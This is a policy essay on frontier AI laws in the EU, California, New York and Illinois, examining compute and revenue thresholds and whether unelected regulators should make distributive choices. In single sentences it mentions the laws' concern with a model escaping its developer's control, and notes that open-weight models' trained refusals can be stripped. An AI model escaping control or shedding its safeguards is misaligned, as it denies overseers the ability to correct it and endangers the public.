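# Winners and losers from frontier AI rules, and whether unelected regulators should choose them

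## Frontier AI rules, delegation and the argument in outline

Frontier AI rules are laws that place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union included such duties in its 2024 AI Act. California and New York passed narrower laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. The American laws target catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must result from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The European rules also cover risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Center for Strategic and International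 Studies (CSIS).

Frontier AI rules burden some developers and countries more than others, and whoever sets a threshold or grants a licence helps decide who bears that burden. A legislature can keep that power or delegate it to another body. One argument for keeping it is that people whom voters can dismiss should decide who gains, and that firms can easily capture the unelected officials who oversee them. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of what the rules contain and who now administers them.

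### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Software built for one job, such as reading X-rays, is not general-purpose. Under the EU's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. The models behind the chatbots and coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all fit this definition.

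"Most capable" is hard to put into a statute, so legislators fall back on something countable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. During training, computers run text through the model, measure its errors and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that fix how it turns inputs into outputs. A common approximation puts the total at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about

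6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is a count of total work, not a speed. A slower cluster that runs for longer reaches the same figure.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above that figure is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which place it in the class of models with systemic risk. The three American states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and count the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The model in the example above would fall under the European duties but not the American ones. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed about fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above the higher one,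 though new releases will have changed the count since.

### Licensing and safety obligations

Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing each model, just as a company must get a regulator's approval before selling a new drug. Under a safety obligation, the developer decides whether to release the model but must publish a safety framework, test the model, report incidents or hire an auditor. Officials can question the developer later and penalise it if it has not complied. An official who can refuse a licence has much more power over a company's fortunes than one who receives its reports.

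OpenAI called for licensing of powerful frontier models in 2023, as CSIS notes, but none of the four laws adopted it. The White House moved toward the idea in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The June order instead set up a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government access before release.

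Two features of the existing laws somewhat resemble licensing. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is closer to registering a company than to getting a drug approved, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither statute lets officials reject it on safety grounds. In the EU, the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this is not licensing either because the power applies after release.

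The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to American securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves investors to judge them. The comparison fits all three state laws fairly well, but fits the EU's rules less well because they require providers to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe them.

### The laws as of late 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. The legislature then replaced most of its text through Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), which the governor signed on March 27, 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). The Illinois House passed its bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*,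 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Dunne (2026) sees the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared scope and definitions.

The California entry below follows AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York entry follows the bill, and the Illinois entry follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU entry draws on the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* for the enforcement powers, and on Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) for the rule that the fine is the higher of two amounts.

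| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who enforces | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of models the Commission designates | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report incidents; cybersecurity | European Commission through its AI Office, since August 2, 2026; fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall | European Commission; Wilson Sonsini; CSIS |
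| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | Attorney General, in court; up to $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended; effective January 1, 2027 | Same two thresholds as California | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Attorney General, in court; up to $1 million, then $3 million; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law | New York State Senate |
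| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act; effective January 1, 2027 | Same two thresholds as California | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement; from 2028, safety framework and yearly independent audit | Attorney General, in court; up to $1 million, then $3 million; the state emergency management agency administers the law | Illinois General Assembly |

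American developers above the compute threshold are divided by revenue. Those with revenue under $500 million must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but they do not have to write a safety framework. The Attorney General's civil penalties for breaking the reporting and framework rules apply only to the large developers. California's legislators intended this difference, and wrote in their findings of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

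The Illinois audit is the one duty here that no other American jurisdiction imposes. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in it, give the auditor the materials it needs, and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore pass.

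Europe's AI Office has so far relied mostly on discussion. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and reserves fines and recalls for cases where these are not enough.

### Delegation by degrees

Delegation is a legislature's grant of power to another body to make rules or decisions. It is usually partial, because deciding who falls under a rule, what they must do and how to treat a particular company are separate powers, and a legislature can delegate one and keep the others.

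At one end, the legislature decides for itself, as California's does on which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust this by regulation. Legislators removed that power, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains, and instead had the Department of Technology recommend changes to the definitions each year, which the Legislature decides whether to make. Leaving the decision to legislators is slower. Under another abandoned draft, the Attorney General would have proposed ways to deal with dangerous smaller developers and then waited for a new statute. CSIS judged that process much slower than the EU's, "albeit more democratic".

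The next step is a ministry, a department that answers to an elected executive. New York's new office is an example, since it sits inside the Department of Financial Services. It can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, but the statute sets the thresholds. The legislature has therefore delegated part of the content of the duties but kept control of their scope.

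The EU has delegated more. The Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, and it can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which lets it change parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. When a provider under investigation offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission may also make them legally binding and close the matter, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Commission's own place on the scale is debatable. Voters do not elect it and its members may not take instructions from national governments, but the European Parliament can dismiss it as a body.

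An independent agency is a public body insulated from day-to-day control by the elected executive and the legislature. Central banks are the standard example, because a finance minister who dislikes an interest rate cannot change it. None of the three states has created such an agency for frontier AI, and the attorneys general who enforce their rules are elected. In America at least, the argument against insulated regulators is therefore mostly about possible future agencies rather than existing ones.

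Power can also pass to private organisations. A self-regulatory body is a private organisation, usually with members from the industry, that writes or enforces rules for that industry; one oversees American stockbrokers. Frontier AI has no full equivalent, but the state laws rely on companies in a similar way. SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for a safety framework. The developer writes the framework and the state can penalise the developer for breaking it, so much of what the law requires of a company is what that company chose to promise. The EU has a milder version of this in its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives detail to broadly worded duties and that most of the relevant providers have signed.

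An international body, to which several states jointly delegate a decision, is the furthest from any one electorate. Outside the EU, no such body can bind frontier developers. The closest equivalent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges that twenty companies signed around the Seoul summit of May 2024.

### The argument and what would defeat it

The argument against delegation has four premises.

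1. Frontier AI rules create winners and losers. This fails if the rules burden every developer and country alike, or if they amount to a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.
2. Setting those rules requires distributive choices, meaning decisions between options that favour different groups where the decider's mandate does not settle which to favour. This fails if a legislature can write a mandate clear enough that only technical questions remain.
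3. Distributive choices belong to elected bodies. This fails if an elected body may rightly hand such choices on while keeping enough control over the result.
4. Insulated bodies that make distributive choices are especially open to regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator by those with a stake in its decisions, towards their interests and away from its public purpose. This fails if the same interests steer elected legislatures and executives at least as easily.

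The conclusion is that legislatures should not delegate these decisions.

The argument gives two separate reasons for its conclusion. If setting the rules requires distributive choices, and such choices belong to elected bodies, the conclusion follows without the claim about capture. That claim is a more practical reason, and it could persuade someone who has no objection in principle to unelected officials making distributive choices. Because it compares agencies with legislatures, evidence that industry has captured agencies does not establish it without evidence about legislatures too. The weakest step is probably from the first premise to the second. A rule can leave some people worse off even if nobody who wrote it had to choose between groups. In that case the winners and losers are real, but they do not support the second premise.

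"Delegate" also needs a more precise definition, because the worry about capture concerns insulated bodies, and a department under an elected governor is not very insulated. Someone could accept all four premises and oppose letting an independent agency set the compute threshold, but still be content for New York's office to decide what an incident report should contain.

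## When a rule with winners and losers counts as a distributive choice

If a legislature orders every large AI developer to hire a safety auditor, auditing firms gain business and developers pay for it. This is a distributive effect, meaning any change a rule makes in who gains and who loses, intended or not. Almost every law has one; a building code, for example, benefits companies that make fire doors.

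Suppose the legislature tells an official to set a compute threshold "in the public interest" and gives no further guidance. The official can pick 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and the lower figure would impose costs on developers of models between the two. The mandate does not settle whether to favour those developers or the people exposed to their models, so the official has to make a distributive choice. If the legislature had written 10²⁵ into the statute, an official applying it would impose the same costs on the same developers, but the legislature would have made the distributive choice.

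Redistribution is a policy whose purpose is to move resources or opportunities from one group to another, such as a levy on large developers to pay for university computing time. Somebody has to choose to redistribute, but it doesn't have to be the official who carries out the policy. A clerk who pays pensions by a statutory formula moves a lot of money without deciding who gets it or how much they get.

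The argument against delegation concerns choices the regulator makes. Such choices are easy to confuse with mere effects, because the same decision can be a distributive choice for a legislature and routine work for an agency.

### Majone's line between regulation and redistribution

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone tried to identify which decisions a democracy can insulate from majorities. In *From the Positive to the Regulatory State* (1997), he divides government intervention in the economy into income redistribution, macroeconomic stabilisation and market regulation. Redistribution covers all transfers between groups of people, regions or countries, along with goods such as primary education that governments compel citizens to consume. Stabilisation aims at satisfactory growth and employment. Regulation corrects market failures: monopoly power, incomplete information, too few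 public goods, and negative externalities, which are costs an activity imposes on people who have no part in it.

The idea of a market failure comes from a theorem in welfare economics. Under certain conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto-optimal allocation, one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. When one of those conditions does not hold, a regulator may be able to make some people better off without making anyone worse off. Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, summarise Majone's view that a political majority would instead pull regulation towards its own short-term preferences, harming the minority and its own long-term interests.

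Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, adds that elected politicians struggle to make credible promises because no legislature can bind the next one. Once a utility has built its network, politicians may be tempted to hold its prices below cost, and a company that expects this will not build. A promise that prices will cover costs is more credible when an independent regulator sets them. Redistribution is different because it has losers by design and requires deciding how to balance efficiency against equity. Majone argues that only a fairly homogeneous political community can legitimately make that decision, which is why he opposes a European social policy.

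Frontier AI rules seem to be regulatory rather than distributive. A catastrophe caused by a model would mostly hurt people who neither built it nor bought it, so the risk is a negative externality. If that were the only consideration, an insulated regulator could set the rules.

Majone himself conceded in 1998 that a regulator's decisions sometimes have consequences outside the narrow field the legislature assigned to it. An environmental measure may eliminate many jobs, and a competition authority's ruling on a merger may matter for industrial policy. When these effects are significant, they create conflicts of value that Majone holds only electorally accountable policy-makers should resolve.

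Majone wanted politicians to do this openly and at the risk of some political damage to themselves. His model was German merger control. If the Federal Cartel Office refuses a merger, the firms can apply to the Minister of Economics, who weighs the Office's findings against the advantages for the whole economy and must first get an opinion from another independent body, the Monopoly Commission. Ministers rarely used this power, though one let Daimler-Benz merge with the aerospace firm MBB. Majone reasons that if politicians can override an agency without political damage, the agency is not independent and its promises are no more credible than theirs, but that an agency loses legitimacy if overriding it is nearly impossible.

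For frontier AI this is a big concession, because rules on who may train or release a model also affect competition, scientific research and relations between countries. But it does not support a general ban on delegation, since Majone lets the agency decide first and gives politicians a way to reverse the decision. He also doesn't say how to measure whether a spillover is "significant", and a developer that loses a case will always think the spillovers in that case are.

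### A continuum instead of a line

In 2006 Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix accepted Majone's principle, agreeing that there are good reasons to keep a policy away from electoral majorities if it is reliably a Pareto improvement. But they doubted that many policies meet this condition, and placed real decisions on a continuum from mostly efficient to mostly redistributive.

Court rulings on property rights are at the efficient end, as are technical decisions such as consumer product standards and safety protection. These have few correct answers, and setting the legal and technical standards has largely settled who gets what. Interest rates and competition policy come next. Governments delegate these because they do not trust themselves to keep to a sensible policy when an election approaches, not because these policies have no losers. Follesdal and Hix note that most, but not all, economists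 and political scientists favour independence here.

Most European market regulation falls in the middle of the spectrum. Nearly everyone gains something from a larger market and cleaner air, but particular groups also win or lose. Firms that produce only for the home market lose when trade opens up, factory owners pay for emissions standards, and part-time workers gain from rules on equal rights. Spending is at the redistributive end. Farmers, depressed regions and research scientists receive large sums, while the cost is spread across so many taxpayers and consumers that few of them notice. Follesdal and Hix conclude that Majone's case for insulation does not apply to policies that allow choices with distributive effects.

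This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that calling a policy "regulation" shows it has no losers. It is less useful as a guide to what an agency may decide, because the continuum combines how much some people lose with how many defensible answers there are. Court rulings and product standards look safe to delegate because they have few defensible answers. An emissions standard can ruin a factory owner and still leave the inspector nothing to decide, whereas a central banker with a vague mandate has a great deal to decide even in a year when nobody loses much. The number of defensible answers matters more to the argument against delegation.

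Follesdal and Hix would insulate a food safety agency from politics only once the laws and standards exist. Legislators have not yet said how much risk a frontier model may carry, so a regulator who had to decide that would be making a choice that comes before the technical work. This is a reason not to put frontier AI rules next to product safety, at the efficient end.

### Tucker's criterion and its two readings

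Paul Tucker, a former central banker at the Bank of England, turned this kind of worry into a rule. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, his summary in The Regulatory Review, he writes that the public does not want independent agencies to "make big choices on distributional questions or basic values". In the slides for a lecture at Columbia University, *Unelected Power* (2018), he gives tax and social security as examples of what to keep away from these agencies. The rule applies only to fully independent agencies, so it would not cover New York's new office.

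The version in Tucker's book, *Unelected Power*, is broader. As quoted in Van 't Klooster's 2020 review in *Economics and Philosophy*, also titled *Unelected Power*, it omits the word "big" and rules out "choices on distributional trade-offs or society's values", along with choices that materially shift political power.

Read strictly, the criterion bars an independent agency from anything with large distributive effects, which would rule out independent central banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge volumes of bonds to stimulate the economy, which raised the price of assets that mostly belong to the rich. The Bank of England estimates, in figures cited by van 't Klooster, that its purchases added about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households and an average of £350,000 to that of the wealthiest. The philosopher Peter Dietsch argues in *Independent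 Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019) that monetary policy now has such significant distributive consequences that respecting the criterion would mean repealing central bank independence. He thinks this would be as undesirable as leaving the consequences unchecked, and looks for other arrangements.

Van 't Klooster reads the criterion more leniently. On his reading, a policy may have distributional effects, even large ones, as long as officials who face a distributional choice can find the answer in their mandate. This is probably what Tucker meant, since the criterion is about choices and Tucker defends independent central banks while acknowledging that their policies have distributional effects. In the lecture slides, he argues that the legislature should set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor, so that the agency does not have to make long-term trade-offs or decide for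 itself what its mission requires.

It may be impossible to write the kind of mandate the lenient reading requires, and van 't Klooster doubts that it can be done for central banks. Central banks hold down prices by slowing growth and keeping some people out of work, but nobody has a clear formula for how far they should go, and the effects are hard to predict. A legislature could keep updating the instructions, but if it did so often enough to settle every choice, the bank would no longer be independent. If van 't Klooster is right, the lenient reading excludes nearly as much as the strict one.

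Some mandates set several goals without ranking them. The American securities regulator must protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and help companies raise capital. Tucker's slides describe a new chair who planned to shift the emphasis to raising capital. If a chair can do that without a new statute, the mandate leaves a distributive choice to whoever holds the post. An AI regulator told to "reduce catastrophic risk while supporting innovation" would be in the same position.

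### The baseline problem

So far, "loser" has meant someone worse off than they would be without the rule. But having no rule also distributes gains and risks, since it leaves the profit from a risky model with its developer and much of the risk with everyone else.

Some invented figures make this easier to see. A developer releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is

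0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million.

The developer has $20 billion in assets and cannot pay more than that, so even if courts hold it fully liable, its expected loss is only $20 million. Other people bear the remaining $480 million of expected loss and are not paid for it.

Now suppose a rule makes the developer spend $100 million on safeguards that halve the chance of disaster. Other people's expected loss falls by $240 million. The developer's falls by only $10 million, so it is a loser compared with having no rule, by $90 million. But compared with a world in which nobody may expose strangers to such a risk without paying them, the developer is a winner, because it still imposes $240 million of expected damage on others without compensating them.

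The arithmetic cannot show which comparison is right, because that depends on whether the developer was entitled to impose the risk. It also leaves out the model's users, who benefit from the model and lose something if safeguards delay it, so the public includes both winners and losers.

Follesdal and Hix make a similar point about the EU. They argue that when the parties to a decision fail to agree, the result tends to favour the right, because market freedoms have something close to constitutional status. They are replying to the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who had argued that European policy must be centrist because so many parties have to agree to it. They admit that the evidence on how far this bias has hurt the left is unsettled.

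For frontier AI, the baseline problem weakens one use of the argument against delegation. Anyone who opposes a rule because it picks winners and losers needs to explain why the existing winners and losers are acceptable. It does not follow that an agency should choose who wins and loses. If anything, there are more distributive choices to worry about, because a regulator who has the power to act and decides not to is also making one.

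### Whether reducing catastrophic risk can leave nobody worse off

In the example, the rule is not a Pareto improvement over having no rule, because the developer loses $90 million. If the public paid the developer $150 million, both would come out ahead. Without that payment, the gains exceed the losses but the developer is still worse off. A lot of regulation that economists call efficient also leaves its losers uncompensated.

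A rule can do better than this if the danger is large enough. Someone gains from a safeguard when

Δp × L > c,

where Δp is the cut in the probability of disaster, L is what that person would lose in the disaster, and c is that person's share of the cost. Members of the public pay little directly, so they pass easily. The developer stands to lose $20 billion and pays $100 million, so it gains only if the safeguards cut the probability by more than half a percentage point. If the risk starts at 2% and the safeguards halve it, the developer gains as well, and the rule is a Pareto improvement as far as these parties are concerned.

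Competition is the main reason a developer might not adopt a safeguard without a law, even if it would gain from it. If a company spends $100 million and six months on safety and a rival does not, the company may lose its customers to that rival and still be exposed to a disaster caused by the rival's model. Every developer could want all of them to take the precaution and still be unwilling to go first. A common rule would then help all of them, which is about as close as frontier AI comes to Majone's ideal case. Even here, some firm will probably do worse than before, such as one whose only advantage was speed.

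This depends on the size of the risk, and estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose another expert puts the starting risk at 1 in 100,000. Halving it would then prevent $2.5 million of expected damage at a cost of $100 million. Under this estimate, the rule is mostly a transfer to the auditors and consultants who sell safeguards, whereas under the first it benefits everyone. There have been too few AI catastrophes to settle the disagreement by counting them.

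A regulator who adopts one of these estimates affects who pays, but this alone does not make it a distributive choice. How likely a model is to help someone build a weapon is a factual question, and a mandate can require officials to use the best available estimate. Deciding how much to act on weak evidence is different, because it puts the burden of proof either on developers, who pay for precautions that may turn out to be pointless, or on the public, which goes without them. A statute could settle most of this, for instance by requiring safeguards whenever an expert panel's median estimate exceeds 1 in 10,000. A statute that requires only "reasonable" precautions leaves the decision to the regulator. How much danger people should accept from someone else's product is surely one of Tucker's basic values.

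Tucker also asks for a settled public consensus on the goal before a legislature insulates a regulator from politics. He contrasts financial crises, which nobody calls for, with environmental policy, on which the public is divided. But nobody calls for dirty rivers either. People disagree about how much to pay for clean ones, and they may disagree in the same way about how much to pay to prevent AI catastrophes. The unanimous vote in the Illinois House suggests wide agreement on reporting and audits, but it is weak evidence of agreement on rules that would cost developers much more.

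### Four hard examples

A weapons-uplift test measures how much further someone can get towards building a weapon with a model's help than without it. A law that applies the same test and pass mark to every model looks neutral, and it is the closest of these examples to a product standard. It still has distributive effects, because a fixed testing bill is a bigger burden for a small company. Whether the regulator makes a distributive choice depends on details that sound technical, such as whether testers first remove a model's trained refusals, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to do. Removing them only from open-weight models makes the test harder for those models' developers to pass. If the legislature tells the regulator to measure the help that a determined attacker could really get, that mostly settles the question, and the regulator is applying the legislature's choice.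 The regulator has more to decide if it also sets the pass mark.

An exemption for small firms openly favours one group. California's legislators made this choice themselves when they wrote a revenue threshold into SB 53, and an official who checks a company's accounts against it makes no distributive choice. If small firms get lighter duties because their models are less dangerous, the legislature is only matching duties to risk. The exemption is also redistribution if it aims to keep small firms in business against larger rivals, because it then moves opportunities from one group to another. Majone pointed out that after privatisation, the new competitors of former monopolies owed their existence to the constraints that regulators put on the incumbents, so regulation in his own sense can also move opportunities between groups. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, so when a small company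 builds a very capable model, the exemption leaves more of the risk with the public.

Banning the release of model weights would harm developers whose business or research depends on publishing them, along with everyone who builds on their work, and would probably please their closed competitors. On the strict reading of Tucker's criterion, no independent agency could impose such a ban. On the lenient reading, whether an agency could do so depends on its instructions. An agency told only to minimise catastrophic risk would have to settle a factual question, whether published weights add to that risk, and ban them if they do, however much researchers lost. Few legislatures would want that. But if they also tell the agency to protect open research, it needs to know how much risk to accept in exchange for how much research. Unless the statute specifies this, the agency is choosing between groups.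 Majone would also return this sort of spillover to elected politicians.

A cap on the number of licences is the hardest of the four to present as technical. An ordinary safety standard admits every developer that meets it, but a cap of five excludes a sixth company even if its model is as safe as the others. Scarcity makes the licences valuable, and every way of allocating them favours some firms over others. An auction favours rich firms, and first come, first served favours established ones. Radio regulation has long had this problem. The American communications regulator must provide a "fair, efficient, and equitable distribution" of radio services, a phrase that Tucker lists among his examples of vague objectives. A legislature could make the choice itself by fixing the number of AI licences and ordering an auction, which the agency would then run. If it fixed only the number and asked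 for a fair distribution, the agency would be choosing the winners.

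## How thresholds decide which developers carry the duties

The four frontier AI laws use thresholds to decide which developers carry the duties, and none of them limits how many companies may build frontier models. A threshold can give two similar companies very different obligations, so developers have a large stake in what it measures and where it is set.

### Estimating training compute

Written as a formula, the six-operations approximation is

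training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and less than half of California's. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations with a model of this size. A compute threshold does not depend on a developer's wealth, so this model alone would not bring Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, under SB 53. The estimate counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in some designs are a fraction of the total. If Llama had used a tenth of its parameters for each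 token, training on the same text would have taken about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds.

Outsiders can calculate training compute this way only when a developer publishes the two inputs, and many don't. In those cases, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch listed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, while CSIS counts the same model above 10²⁶.

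The mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10²⁵, from about a dozen developers, including Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei and the oil company Aramco. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶. Eight had no estimate, so more models may have passed that mark. Still, a legislature that chose California's threshold over the EU's at that time would probably have spared most of these developers the duties.

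### California's two-part test

SB 53 places its heavier duties on developers that meet both its 10²⁶ compute threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. A developer meets the compute threshold as soon as it starts training a large enough model. The revenue threshold is based on the previous calendar year.

The compute threshold exempts companies that are large but do little frontier training. A bank with $50 billion in revenue and a small in-house model has no duties. A company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably has none either, because the definition in AGORA's copy of the statute refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

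The revenue threshold spares newcomers from the heavier duties, including some very well-funded ones, because revenue measures sales and not resources. A start-up with $10 billion from investors and no product could train the world's largest model and still have only the lighter duties. A large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales, because the statute adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. But if a technology giant holds a minority stake in a start-up without controlling it, the giant's revenue does not count toward the start-up's total.

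So far the revenue part may have made little difference. The three models that CSIS counted above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 came from xAI and OpenAI, which both expected revenues in the billions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) predicts roughly this. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can usually pay for regulatory scrutiny too, so a compute threshold already spares most small developers. That argument gets weaker as a run of 10²⁶ operations gets cheaper, and the revenue part then matters more.

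### The jump in cost at the line

Some illustrative figures show what happens to a company near the revenue threshold. Suppose that crossing it costs $5 million a year in compliance, and that the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue. To break even it needs

$5 million ÷ 0.20 = $25 million

of extra revenue. If it has $499 million in revenue and wins contracts worth another $11 million, it earns $2.2 million more and pays $5 million, so it would have been better off without the contracts. Only above $524 million does growth pay again. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the same $5 million is a hundredth of one percent.

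A company in this position has a reason to postpone a sale until January, or to sell itself to a larger rival that already carries the duties. The compute threshold creates a similar jump, and developers can avoid it more easily. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could get under it by dropping 5% of the training text, and would probably lose very little performance. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that developers can exploit unsettled questions about what to count. For example, training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and a statute may not specify whether the repeated work counts twice. Regulators who suspect this may audit the training process, which costs both sides money without improving safety.

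Legislators could soften the jump in costs by phasing duties in. If compliance costs rose by $50,000 for each extra $1 million of revenue between $500 million and $600 million, the company would keep 15 cents of each extra dollar and would always gain by growing. Some duties are easy to phase in this way, such as audits, which could become more frequent as revenue grows. Others, such as publishing a safety framework, can't be divided.

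### How a fixed threshold ages

The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At that rate, the largest run in about 17 months will be ten times the size of today's. Computation also gets cheaper, so companies well behind the leaders start to cross a threshold that legislators set for the leaders. In July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), only one model available in the EU was officially reported to have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though outside estimates put a few others above that level.

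*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528.

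The three models that CSIS counted in May 2026 look far behind this, but secrecy probably explains part of the gap. The count did not include Anthropic's Mythos, which a comment under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates took about 10²⁷ operations, based on the chips the company could have run for three months. The estimate is rough, but Mythos would fall below California's threshold only if the estimate were too high by a factor of ten.

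One remedy is a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning find that this would cover 14 to 16 new models each year. It would also make a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so its training would have raised a relative threshold to 4.6 × 10²⁵. Llama 3.1 405B would then have fallen below the threshold, and Meta would no longer have had duties for that model, even though it was no safer than before.

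Growth in training runs makes a fixed threshold cover too much. Other changes make it cover too little, because developers have found ways to get strong models from less training compute. One is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a developer has the 405-billion-parameter model write 1 trillion tokens, and then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them. Writing takes only the two operations per parameter that a prediction needs, so the sums are

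- writing the text: 2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² ≈ 0.8 × 10²⁴;
- training the smaller model: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² ≈ 0.4 × 10²⁴.

The total is about an eighth of the EU threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the AI Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data, but that doesn't change the outcome here. Counting the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that went into the larger model would change it, and Epoch AI considers it an open question whether a regulator should. Leaving them out favours companies that follow the leaders cheaply, while counting them could put frontier duties on a start-up for a model that cost it very little. If the statute leaves this apparently technical question open, whoever settles it also chooses which companies gain and which lose.

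New York's legislators tried to set a threshold for distilled models themselves. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered those that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably in response to the cheap R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CSIS thinks legislators dropped the clause because it would have missed small, powerful models that developers might make with other techniques.

Developers have also moved computation from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, to post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and shapes how the model behaves and reasons. Until about September 2024, most developers of language models spent a hundred times more on pretraining than on post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer kind of post-training matches an older model with $200 million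 of pretraining. This is probably how OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding while using less training compute. California counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but the total still falls because developers save much more on pretraining than they add in post-training. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than either GPT-5 or GPT-4.5.

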